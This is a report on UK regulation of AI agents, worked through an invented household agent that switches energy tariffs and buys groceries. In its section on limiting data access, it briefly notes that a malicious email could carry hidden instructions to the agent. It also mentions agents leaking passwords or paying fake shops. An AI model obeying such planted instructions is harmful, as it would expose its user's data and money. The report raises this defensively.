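# How the United Kingdom regulates and tests AI agents

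## The regulators, their powers and the products they oversee

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans steps and uses tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction. A chatbot asked about energy tariffs returns a list, while an agent can choose a tariff, fill in the supplier's form and confirm the switch. The United Kingdom has no general statute on artificial intelligence, so anyone who launches an agent there has to comply with data protection, consumer, competition, financial services and online safety law, much of which Parliament wrote with other products in mind. Several regulators enforce those laws, each in its own field. A government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but it cannot order companies to do anything.

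### What counts as an agent

Four regulators handle most of the regulation of digital products. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) deals with personal data, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) with competition and consumer law, Ofcom with communications and online safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with financial firms. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments", and agentic AI as systems made of such agents. The word "increasingly" sets no threshold for how autonomous a service must be, and the DRCF said it was not attempting a definition for all its members to share.

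Its more useful working test is whether a service takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. Searching the web is not enough, since many ordinary assistants can do that. An agent runs a loop in which it plans, acts (usually by calling other software), checks the result and plans again, and it often keeps a memory of past dealings with the user. The underlying model doesn't have to be a language model; the DRCF would count some recommender systems too. Whether a product is called an agent makes little legal difference, because the duties depend on what it does and to whom.

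How much an agent does alone matters more. The DRCF set out five levels of autonomy:

- A tool does only what the user asks in the moment, such as summarising a document.
- An assistant plans a few steps and proposes them, but leaves the user to carry them out.
- An operator handles a bounded job from start to finish once someone authorises it, for example an expense claim.
- A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, and asks for approval when the stakes are high.
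- An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most deployments at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two levels largely theoretical. That judgement quickly became outdated. In October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons that frontier agents were increasingly able to act on their own and that officials had begun to plan for incidents in which agents cause serious harm.

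It also matters whose agent it is. Some firms use agents to serve their customers. The DRCF imagined a large retailer whose agent recommends products, answers complaints, books deliveries and issues refunds up to a preset limit. The retailer chooses the agent and sets its limits, and the customer has to deal with it.

A personal AI agent acts for an individual rather than a firm, by buying, booking, switching providers or paying, and firms have to decide how to deal with it. Nous, which compares household bills in Britain, is an early example of a similar service. A company usually supplies the agent, and the DRCF warned that suppliers may tune agents to serve their own commercial interests through partnerships they do not disclose to users.

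Other agents work inside an organisation. The insurer Allianz uses seven together to process claims for spoiled food, and the CMA runs one to detect drip pricing, the practice of adding compulsory charges late in a purchase. An internal agent may never communicate with a customer, but its work can still affect whether a customer gets paid, as at Allianz.

### Why there is no AI statute

The present arrangement goes back to a white paper of March 2023, from the Conservative government of Rishi Sunak. In DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set five principles for AI in every sector:

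- safety, which takes in security and robustness
- transparency, with explanations of how a system reaches its results where the use calls for them
- fairness
- accountability, backed by proper governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a decision and have it put right

Under this regulator-led approach, existing regulators were to apply the principles within their own fields, and there would be no new AI regulator. DSIT argued mainly that the same model carries very different risks in different uses, so the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, a chatbot that summarises a long article poses little danger, but one that gives medical advice could endanger people. Ministers also feared that rigid new requirements would hold back innovation and quickly become outdated.

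The government acknowledged at the outset that companies were unsure which rules applied to them. They had complained of a patchwork of laws with no overarching framework. DSIT planned to address this through coordination by central government and, later, a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. Even that duty would have been mild, since a regulator can have regard to a principle and still decide against it. Parliament has never enacted the duty, so the principles do not bind any company.

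Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's planned legislation, repeated the aim, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *The UK's AI framework still in developmental stages*, but named no AI bill. Ministers planned a bill that would have required companies to give their models to AISI for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, but they kept postponing it because they feared a backlash from the new American administration. By December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be no bill, as Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) recorded. None of the 37 bills in the King's Speech of May 2026 proposed further regulation of AI, although one would put regulatory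 sandboxes on a statutory footing, the law firm Osborne Clarke reported in its *Regulatory Outlook*. In a sandbox, a regulator temporarily relaxes certain rules so that a business can test a new product.

The government's reasons for not passing new AI laws have shifted. Ministers still hold, as they did in 2023, that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated under existing rules at the point of use, according to a parliamentary answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces under the title *Artificial Intelligence*. More recently, on 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The point-of-use argument is a case against a general AI act, but it leaves room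 for a short statute aimed at frontier developers, which Labour once proposed. The concern about access applies to that short statute and has little bearing on how Britain should treat a shopping agent.

The government has not ruled out legislation. In September, a spokesperson accepted that the existing framework might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). One parliamentary committee called for an AI bill that same month, and another pressed for new legislation in November. On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment on AI-related incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the Lords and is meant to protect essential services (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) interprets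 the new clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that interpretation is right, Britain could gain a power over frontier developers through a cyber security law, without passing an AI act.

### Who holds the AI brief

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out how DSIT's work was split among three departments. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and AISI. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service. Science and innovation joined business in a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported that Reynolds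 was appointed secretary of state for the renamed department.

Narayan has been Minister for Artificial Intelligence since 20 July, jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, and he attends Cabinet, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. The regulators kept their powers through these changes. Some older sources still describe the previous arrangements, including CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, a law firm's guide, which places AISI within DSIT.

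### What each body can do

Seven bodies come up repeatedly in connection with AI agents. Four of them, the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom, can fine companies and order them to change what they do. The other three advise, test or make recommendations.

The CMA enforces competition and consumer law across the economy. It can decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court first. It can also designate the largest technology firms as having "strategic market status" and impose special requirements on them.

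The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms and decides who may carry on regulated financial business. Its rules bind the firms it authorises, and it can fine them or withdraw their permission to trade. It has written no rules specifically for AI, and holds firms that use agents to the same standards as other firms.

The ICO enforces data protection law against companies and public bodies. It can demand information from an organisation, order it to stop using personal data in a particular way, and fine it. Under a 2025 Act, the ICO is becoming a new body, the Information Commission.

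Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting, radio spectrum and online safety. The DRCF has pointed out that an agent that searches several websites for a user might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of users coming across illegal content or content harmful to children.

According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government's technical authority on cyber security and leads the UK's defence against cyber threats. It does not issue fines, but its advice still has some force for companies because the ICO, the FCA and Ofcom draw on it when they set their own security requirements.

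AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in early 2025. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp* reports that some observers read the change as a move away from caution about AI and towards national interest. More than 100 technical specialists at AISI test what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards hold. They get access to a model before its release only if the developer agrees. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In October Narayan described weeks of work with the laboratories and the US government to keep AISI's access, and said that it was then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon,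 among other models. Officials reportedly fear that creating a regulator would put the voluntary arrangement at risk.

The Law Commission is an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms. Who pays when an AI agent causes loss depends largely on old general law, the kind the Commission usually reviews. Only Parliament or the courts can change that law.

### Which documents bind

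These bodies and their ministers publish a great deal about AI, and the documents can look much alike. Their force differs enormously.

Acts of Parliament and the regulations ministers make under them bind everyone they cover, and courts enforce them. The FCA's rules also bind authorised firms. A regulator can fine a company only on the basis of an Act, regulations or binding rules like these.

The next step down is a statutory code, which a regulator writes because Parliament, or a minister acting under a statute, requires it to. Under data protection law, breaking such a code is not an offence in itself, but courts and the regulator must take the code into account where it is relevant, so a company that ignores it will need a good explanation. The ICO must write such a code on AI and automated decisions, and the DRCF expects the code to address some of the concerns about agents.

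Guidance is a regulator's interpretation of what the law requires. A company may depart from it and still comply with the law if it can show that it met the legal duty another way. Few companies try this without advice, because the regulator also decides which cases to pursue.

A joint statement sets out a position that several regulators share. It adds no duties and gives no regulator another's powers, but it is decent evidence of how they will interpret existing duties. A foresight paper carries the least weight. The DRCF's paper on agents is one, and it states on its first page that it should not be taken as a sign of any member's current or future policy.

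A single document can mix recommendations with binding rules. The DRCF paper recommends clear thresholds at which an agent must stop and ask for human approval, but nobody could fine a company merely for ignoring that recommendation. The same paper also describes the FCA's Consumer Duty, which obliges financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm that ignores that duty can face serious penalties, because the duty is in the FCA's rules, whether or not the DRCF mentions it. White papers and ministerial speeches are statements of intention. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but that promise changes no company's obligations until Parliament passes legislation.

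### The household agent

To illustrate the rules, this report uses an invented example, a UK start-up with a turnover of £40 million that sells a household agent. This personal AI agent reads its customer's email and bank data, switches energy tariffs and buys groceries. It may spend up to £300 a month (£3,600 a year) without asking. On the DRCF's scale it falls between an operator and a collaborator, because each job is bounded but the agent can start one unprompted.

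The start-up builds its product on another company's frontier model. It chooses the tools, the instructions and the spending limit, and depends on its supplier for the rest. AISI may have tested the model before release, if the supplier agreed. The start-up would learn something about the model from that testing, but very little about its own product, which has its own connections to inboxes, bank accounts and shops.

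Which regulators oversee the household agent depends on what it does. None licenses it as an AI product, because no such licence exists. The ICO covers reading email, and both the ICO and the FCA cover the use of bank data. The CMA covers choosing and buying on a customer's behalf. Ofgem, which is not a member of the DRCF, regulates the energy suppliers involved when the agent switches tariffs.

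## Finding out which rules apply and approaching the regulators

UK regulators look at what an agent does, so a company can find out which rules apply by listing its agent's actions. Suppose the household agent reads an email warning that the customer's fixed energy tariff is about to end. It compares prices on several websites, recommends a cheaper supplier, accepts the new contract and sets up the payments. A month later it posts a comment about the new supplier on a neighbourhood forum. What the customer sees as one errand could involve all four members of the DRCF, as well as Ofgem.

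| What the household agent does | Regulator | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and remembers email | ICO | Data protection law |
| Searches several sites for tariffs or groceries | Possibly Ofcom | Online Safety Act, if the agent counts as a search service |
| Recommends a product | CMA | Consumer law |
| Buys groceries or switches supplier | CMA, and Ofgem for the energy supplier | Consumer law, and Ofgem's rules for suppliers |
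| Reads bank data and pays | FCA and ICO | Financial services law and data protection law |
| Posts a comment on a forum | Ofcom, which regulates the forum | Online Safety Act |

The rows overlap. Nearly every action uses the customer's personal data, so data protection law applies to almost all of them. In its March 2026 foresight paper, the DRCF gave the similar example of a retail assistant, which could raise concerns under data protection, network security, financial, online safety, competition and consumer law at the same time.

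Several regulators can also take an interest in the same mistake, and satisfying one would not satisfy the others. The DRCF worried that an agent managing an inbox might share passwords or confidential emails. If the household agent passed a bank security code to a fake shop, the ICO could ask why the start-up had not protected the data, and the FCA could ask about the payment that followed. The CMA might also take an interest if the start-up had advertised its product as safe.

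### When the Online Safety Act reaches an agent

Ofcom's role is the hardest to predict, because the Online Safety Act covers particular kinds of service and an agent may or may not be one of them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three:

- user-to-user services, where people share messages, images, comments or other data with other people
- search services, which let users search more than one website or database
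- services that publish pornographic material, which must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it

A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom wrote this about chatbots, but the tests depend on what a service can do, so they should work for agents as well.

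The household agent may meet the search test because it looks across different suppliers and shops. An agent confined to one supermarket's catalogue would probably be outside the definition. The start-up could argue that its customers never search, since they ask for a cheaper tariff and the agent does the looking. That argument is weak if the agent shows customers a list of results, and somewhat stronger if it just makes the switch. The start-up would be wise to assume that the Act applies.

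The start-up is less likely to be running a user-to-user service. Its agent sends emails for customers, but the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* notes an exemption for services where the only user-generated content is email, text messages or one-to-one live voice calls. The start-up would lose the exemption if it added, for example, a page where customers swap tips about tariffs.

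When the agent posts on somebody else's forum, the forum has the duties. Ofcom treats AI-generated content that users share on a user-to-user service the same as content a person wrote. A comment the agent posts on a customer's instructions would most naturally count as the customer's own.

If the Act does apply, assessing and reducing the risks shouldn't be a huge task for an agent that deals in groceries and electricity. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* says the regulator won't expect the same of a small, low-risk service as of the largest or riskiest ones. Companies that are unsure whether the Act applies can use Ofcom's online "regulation checker" or send it an enquiry, as Lindsey Fussell, then its interim head of online safety, told them in an open letter. The Act is concerned with content, so it gives Ofcom no role when an agent orders the wrong food.

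Ministers now want to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) introduces a seven-week consultation that opened on 8 December 2026. The government plans to create a new category of AI services under Ofcom, and it has already decided to close the gap and is consulting on how, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). Ministers already have the necessary powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

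The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reported that the new category would cover user-facing generative AI services, with some targeted exemptions. Providers would have to assess risks and put safety controls in place against illegal content, including fraud, and Ofcom could fine them in proportion to their global revenue. Unless the household agent was exempt, its provider would then have duties on illegal content whether or not the agent counted as a search service. That classification would still matter for the Act's separate duties to protect children from legal but harmful content.

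### What firms found unclear

The DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) asked companies where they most needed clarity about agents, and suggested data protection, liability, consumer protection, competition and copyright. It was open from 10 October to 6 November 2025. The DRCF said it was gathering information and did not plan to give advice, so respondents could not expect answers to their own questions.

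The call was part of a new Thematic Innovation Hub, through which the four regulators meet companies to discuss one technology at a time. The hub also ran a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. In April 2026 the DRCF's *Key Takeaways* (2026) summarised what firms had told it.

Consent was one difficulty, because an agent keeps working after the customer's first instruction and it becomes less clear over time what the customer still wants. Firms suggested that permission should expire when the job is done, so an agent looking for a mortgage would stop once the customer has one. They were also unsure who is responsible when another company's agent acts inside their systems, and proposed "Know Your Agent" checks, a clearly identified "issuer of record" and switches to shut an agent down. Data protection law took a lot of time to work through, and small companies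 and sole traders in particular wanted guidance.

Firms also asked regulators not to sort products into "agentic" and "not agentic". They preferred duties that increase with an agent's autonomy and the risk of its particular use. They wanted common standards across all of a customer's dealings with an agent, and UK requirements that fit with the EU's AI Act. Much of this reflects suppliers' views. Salesforce and Skyscanner, two of the participants the DRCF quoted, are developing agents or exploring their use. The DRCF later sought evidence on consumers' interests in AI through its *Call for Input* (2026), which closed on 2 September.

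The foresight paper of 31 March 2026 dealt with some of these concerns. In it, all four regulators agreed that existing law applies to agents, and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying. The DRCF gave less guidance on responsibility within a chain of agents. It accepted that errors passing from one agent to another could make it difficult to establish who was responsible, and suggested that companies map their systems. The paper also did not promise convergence with the EU's approach. The law firm Ashurst noted that it acknowledges an apparent divergence, and expected this to affect companies that operate in both markets.

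Lawyers have treated the paper as a sign of what regulators will look for, although it isn't policy. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) drew practical instructions from it, such as keeping records that an auditor could follow, giving agents access only to the data they need, and telling consumers plainly when a business is using an agent.

### The joint statement's questions

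The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, deals with personal AI agents in particular. It describes each regulator's current work and how existing law applies to these products. The regulators want firms to consider how others will recognise an agent, what authority it has, whose commercial interests it serves, who is accountable for it and how customers can get redress. The start-up could answer as follows.

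A supermarket should be able to tell when it is dealing with software, and whose software it is. Whenever the household agent contacts a shop or supplier, it could identify itself and the start-up, and prove that a real customer has authorised it. If it logged in with the customer's password instead, the shop would have no way of knowing that it was dealing with software.

The £300 monthly limit leaves open several questions about the agent's authority. Suppose the agent signs a 12-month energy contract at £150 a month. No single payment exceeds the limit, yet the agent has committed the customer to £1,800. If it also buys £200 of groceries in a month, the total is £350, so the start-up needs to decide beforehand whether energy bills count towards the limit. It would be safer for the agent to ask the customer before signing any contract longer than a month. Permission to switch tariffs could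 end once the switch has gone through, as in the mortgage example.

If the start-up takes commission from energy suppliers, it has a conflict of interest. It should tell customers about the commission before the agent switches them, and let them see any cheaper tariff the agent passed over. Charging a subscription and refusing commission would remove that particular conflict.

The start-up is accountable to its customers for the agent even when a fault begins in its supplier's model. It needs records of what the agent read, decided and did to be able to explain a bad purchase to a customer or a regulator. It also needs someone in charge who can turn the agent off.

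A customer who receives £80 of unwanted food should not have to work out whether the model, the agent or the shop caused the mistake. The start-up could run a single complaints desk that can cancel orders and refund money, and settle with its suppliers afterwards who bears the cost.

### The complaint about late engagement

On 16 November the regulators wrote to the chancellor, the secretaries of state for digital and for business, and the minister for AI. The DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) updates ministers on the regulators' work and sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring these agents to market. The regulators published the letter, so it also addressed those firms.

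The regulators wrote that some firms had come forward early and constructively, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Tom Loosemore (2026), a digital government commentator, quoted the passage in *Latest Agentic Score* and took it as a warning to the big technology companies, giving Meta's Muse as an example of the agents concerned. The words "across the relevant regulators" suggest that a company may have spoken to one regulator but not the others.

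Approaching the regulators before launch seems better than staying silent, because they can still investigate after launch, when changes to the product cost more. A company might understandably hold back, since it would be describing an unreleased product to bodies that can later fine it, and an informal conversation gives it no binding approval in return.

The regulators have also admitted that the existing framework may have gaps, and the Online Safety Act's treatment of standalone chatbots is a clear example. Ofcom said a year before the present consultation that it could act only on harms the Act covers, and that any change to its powers was up to government and Parliament.

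### What the DRCF cannot do

The DRCF has no powers of its own, so it cannot fine a company, license an agent or excuse anyone from a legal duty. The DRCF's *Innovating With Generative AI in the DRCF Member Regulators* (June 2026) describes it as a voluntary forum for collaboration, and it is not a separate legal entity.

In its 2025 call for views, the DRCF said that it would treat anything respondents sent as having gone to each of the four regulators, and that the public might be able to obtain it through a freedom of information request. A start-up with commercial secrets should ask what terms apply before it sends the DRCF anything.

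The start-up would still need to deal with each regulator separately. It should start with the FCA, because some payment and account services need FCA authorisation before they launch. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so the start-up should read it even if it doesn't see itself as a financial firm. The start-up should approach the ICO and the CMA while it can still change what data the agent collects and what customers agree to. It should give every regulator, including Ofgem, the same written description of the product, with its answers on authority, commission and redress.

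## Handling personal data lawfully

Before the household agent can switch an energy tariff, it has to find out who the customer is, what she pays and when her contract ends. All of this is personal data, so the UK GDPR applies from the first email the agent opens. The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018 supplements it. Neither has separate rules for agents. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

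The ICO has explained its views on agents in several non-binding documents. In January it published a Tech Futures report on agentic AI. On 8 October it opened a call for evidence with a 37-page paper that sets out its current interpretation of the law and asks companies how they are dealing with it. The call closed on 20 November, and the responses will inform ICO guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

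In one example, an email in early January warns a customer that her fixed tariff ends on the 31st. The agent finds the email, looks up her past bills, compares offers, picks one, fills in the new supplier's form and confirms the switch. The start-up has to meet most of its duties before any of this happens.

### Who answers for the data

A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and has the main legal duties. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties. The start-up is a controller because it designed the agent, chose its tools and decided what it would do with people's emails.

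The customer also makes some choices, such as what to ask the agent to do. But the UK GDPR does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, and a company that supplies the means of processing the data cannot claim that exemption. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the Tech Futures report, gives a practical reason for holding suppliers responsible: members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to maintain controls on an agent, especially one that works faster than they can follow.

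Whether the model provider is a processor or a controller depends on what it does with the data. If it only runs the start-up's requests and returns the results, it is probably a processor, and the two companies need a written contract that says so. If it keeps customers' emails to train its next model, it is using them for its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. The energy supplier is also a controller for the customer record it creates when it receives the form.

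The start-up may not learn enough from a contract about what its supplier does. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, the ICO told organisations to get evidence of a supplier's data sources, purposes and controls rather than rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. This is also good advice for buying a frontier model, though a company with a £40 million turnover may struggle to get such evidence from a large laboratory. The ICO asked in its call for evidence what developers should tell the companies that deploy their models, so it seems to regard this as unsettled.

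### Choosing a lawful basis and a purpose

Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, one of the grounds listed in the UK GDPR. For the customer's own data, the natural choice is contract, since the start-up has to read her bills to provide the service she signed up for. This basis covers only processing that is necessary for that service, so it would not cover reading messages from her sister.

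Her sister and everyone else who writes to that inbox have no contract with the start-up. If the agent handles their messages while looking for the bill, the start-up will probably have to rely on legitimate interests, a basis that requires it to weigh its own interests against theirs. That balance is much easier to defend if the agent processes very little of those messages.

Information about health, religion, ethnicity and certain other sensitive matters is special category data, which organisations can use only if they meet a further legal condition. An agent can end up with such data without anyone asking for it. For example, if the customer uses a lot of electricity at night and has emails from a kidney clinic, a model could easily infer that she has dialysis at home. The ICO expects organisations to assess beforehand whether their agent could draw such inferences. If it could, they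 must either have a lawful basis and a special category condition and tell people about the possibility, or restrict the agent technically so that it doesn't make or use such inferences.

Explicit consent is the obvious condition, but the ICO doubts it will work unless people have a genuine choice. The customer should therefore be able to switch tariffs without letting the agent consider her health. The start-up could block health inferences by default and offer a separate option to customers who want help telling their supplier about medical equipment. It also needs to know where the agent's inferences go, because it would have to remove them if a customer withdrew her consent.

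The start-up also has to specify its purpose for using personal data. The ICO worries that organisations will define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. For example, "helping to run your household" would justify almost any use of an inbox, whereas "finding and arranging a cheaper energy contract" is narrow enough for an outsider to check. Remembering the customer's preferences for next year and improving the product are separate purposes, and the start-up should assess each on its own.

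Reforms under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 give UK organisations much more room to reuse personal data for training and developing AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. They would still need a lawful basis for that reuse. In its call for evidence, the ICO asked for real examples of how companies judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

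### Limiting what the agent can reach

The UK GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. For the tariff switch, the agent needs the customer's name and address, meter number, current tariff and its end date, about a year's energy use, and payment details, but not ten years of her email.

Developers interviewed by the ICO disagreed about how strictly to apply this to agents. Some wanted users to choose at the start what an agent could see, and perhaps to allow more access once it had proved reliable. Others preferred wide access from the beginning, because an agent with more context learns faster and gives more personalised results. The ICO says organisations must not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. It compares this to the principle of least privilege in computer security, under which each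 user or program gets only the access its job requires.

An agent with narrow access can miss facts that matter. If it can't see the customer's calendar, it won't know that she is moving house in March, and might commit her to a year's contract on a flat she is about to leave. The start-up can avoid this particular mistake by asking her before the switch whether she plans to move, which is far less intrusive than reading her calendar.

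The start-up would do best to enforce the limits outside the model. A simple filter could pass on only messages from energy companies, and another could show the agent only the customer's payments to her current supplier. Access to the bank account itself depends on separate rules about her consent. Instructing the model to ignore everything else is weaker protection, because a malicious email could contain hidden instructions. The start-up also has to keep each customer's data separate, so that one household's bills never appear in another's session.

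### Assessing risks, errors and memory

An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. The household agent would almost certainly need one, because it combines email and bank data from many people and acts on what it finds. Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising the ICO's report, noted that automating complex tasks quickly makes an agent more likely to take decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which trigger stricter requirements. The start-up should identify any such decisions in its assessment.

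One of the main risks is that when a language model invents or misreads a fact, an agent can copy the error into other systems. The ICO calls this "cascading hallucinations". Suppose the household agent misreads the customer's annual electricity use of 2,700 kilowatt-hours as 7,200. It may choose the wrong tariff. It also enters the figure on the new supplier's form, so the supplier sets her monthly payment far too high. If the agent saves the figure in its memory, it will use it again in next year's comparison.

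Correcting the original bill won't undo any of this. The start-up has to correct the agent's memory, tell the supplier and look for other decisions that relied on the figure. That is much easier if the agent stores each fact with its source and date, and rereads the latest bill before a new switch. The ICO notes that repairs can range from resetting a user's preferences to changing the model.

The start-up's own staff can also create risks. An employee might set up a temporary agent to sort customer complaints and delete it the same afternoon, before the company's data protection officer knows it exists. The ICO suggests setting clear limits on how employees may use agents and having data protection and security staff work more closely together.

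### Informing people and honouring their rights

The start-up has to tell customers who it is, what data it uses and why, and what rights they have. It should do this when they sign up, in terms specific enough for them to understand that the agent will read their bills. People such as the customer's sister are harder to inform. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organisation is handling their information and so can't exercise their rights over it.

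Those rights include getting a copy of one's data, correcting it, objecting to its use and, in many cases, having it erased. An organisation normally has a month to respond. That is manageable for an ordinary database, but an agent may have spread the data across its memory, its logs, its model provider and the websites it used. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant using incorrect information. A future agent might draw on a vast number of datasets and add its own inferences, which would make it hard to find the original error or trace all its effects.

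Erasure is harder still if personal data has been used to train a model. After two years of ICO scrutiny, ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have changed how they handle personal data or promised to. But the ICO accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model is still an unsolved problem (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The start-up can largely avoid this problem by keeping customers' data out of training and storing it in a separate memory that the company can delete.

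Good records make most of these rights workable. In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counted 30 requests in the call for evidence. Eight concerned transparency, more than any other theme. The ICO asked about summaries after each task, audit trails showing whose data an agent used, and logs that reveal any tampering. But a permanent log full of customers' emails would create a new privacy problem. The start-up could instead record which bill the agent read and when, without copying the bill, and delete the record after a fixed period.

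A statutory regime for data protection complaints has also applied since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The start-up must give customers a way to complain to it directly and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

### When the agent decides alone

The law has extra rules for important decisions that software makes without real human involvement. Under the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, people had a right not to be subject to such a decision unless it was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent.

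The Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply retroactively. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations can now make the automated decisions these articles cover on most lawful bases.

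Two restrictions remain. An organisation cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a new basis for certain pre-approved purposes in the public interest. And if the decision uses special category data, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition. In the latter case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or permitted by law. The second restriction could apply if an agent let a suspected illness influence its choice of tariff.

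Where the rules apply, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets three tests for whether the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be significant, and it must have been made without meaningful human involvement. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May. In mid-November the ICO still described its guidance and statutory code as forthcoming, so the start-up has to work from the draft.

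In the ICO's view, a decision involves some evaluation of personal information. A shop that automatically rejects a type of payment card only applies a rule that a human set. The household agent does more when it estimates the customer's future energy use and chooses a contract to suit her budget.

A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly serious one. Refusing an online credit application counts, while recommending a film usually doesn't. The tariff switch commits the customer to a contract that may last a year, which changes her legal obligations. It could also seriously affect someone who is already behind with her bills. If an organisation can't reliably tell which people a decision will seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

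The start-up could reasonably argue that most of the ICO's examples involve organisations judging people, such as lenders, landlords and employers, whereas the household agent does a job its customer asked for. The draft doesn't settle how the rules apply to a personal agent like this. Still, the start-up would lose little by providing the safeguards, and it would avoid rebuilding the product if the final guidance required them.

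Human involvement is meaningful only if a person reviews the decision before it takes effect, has the authority to change it, and understands the system and the relevant facts well enough to do so. Designing the agent doesn't count, and occasional spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. It is unclear whether the customer's approval would be enough. She can refuse the switch, but the ICO expects a reviewer to have suitable training, and she may have seen only a price and a button. Showing her the main alternatives, the contract length and the usage figure would make her approval more meaningful, and she might notice the 7,200 figure.

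### Can human review keep up?

A common objection is that human review fails once agents act quickly and in large numbers, because reviewers fall behind and start to approve whatever they see. The ICO accepts part of this, writing that organisations may be unable to monitor a growing number of agents effectively and might need other agents to supervise them. A supervising agent may catch mistakes, but its review doesn't count as human involvement under the law.

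Evidence from older, slower systems gives the objection some support. According to Chambers and Partners, when the ICO looked at automated decisions in recruitment, it found that employers needed a wider range of safeguards than they appeared to have. Employers that fall short when software sorts job applications seem unlikely to do better with an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour.

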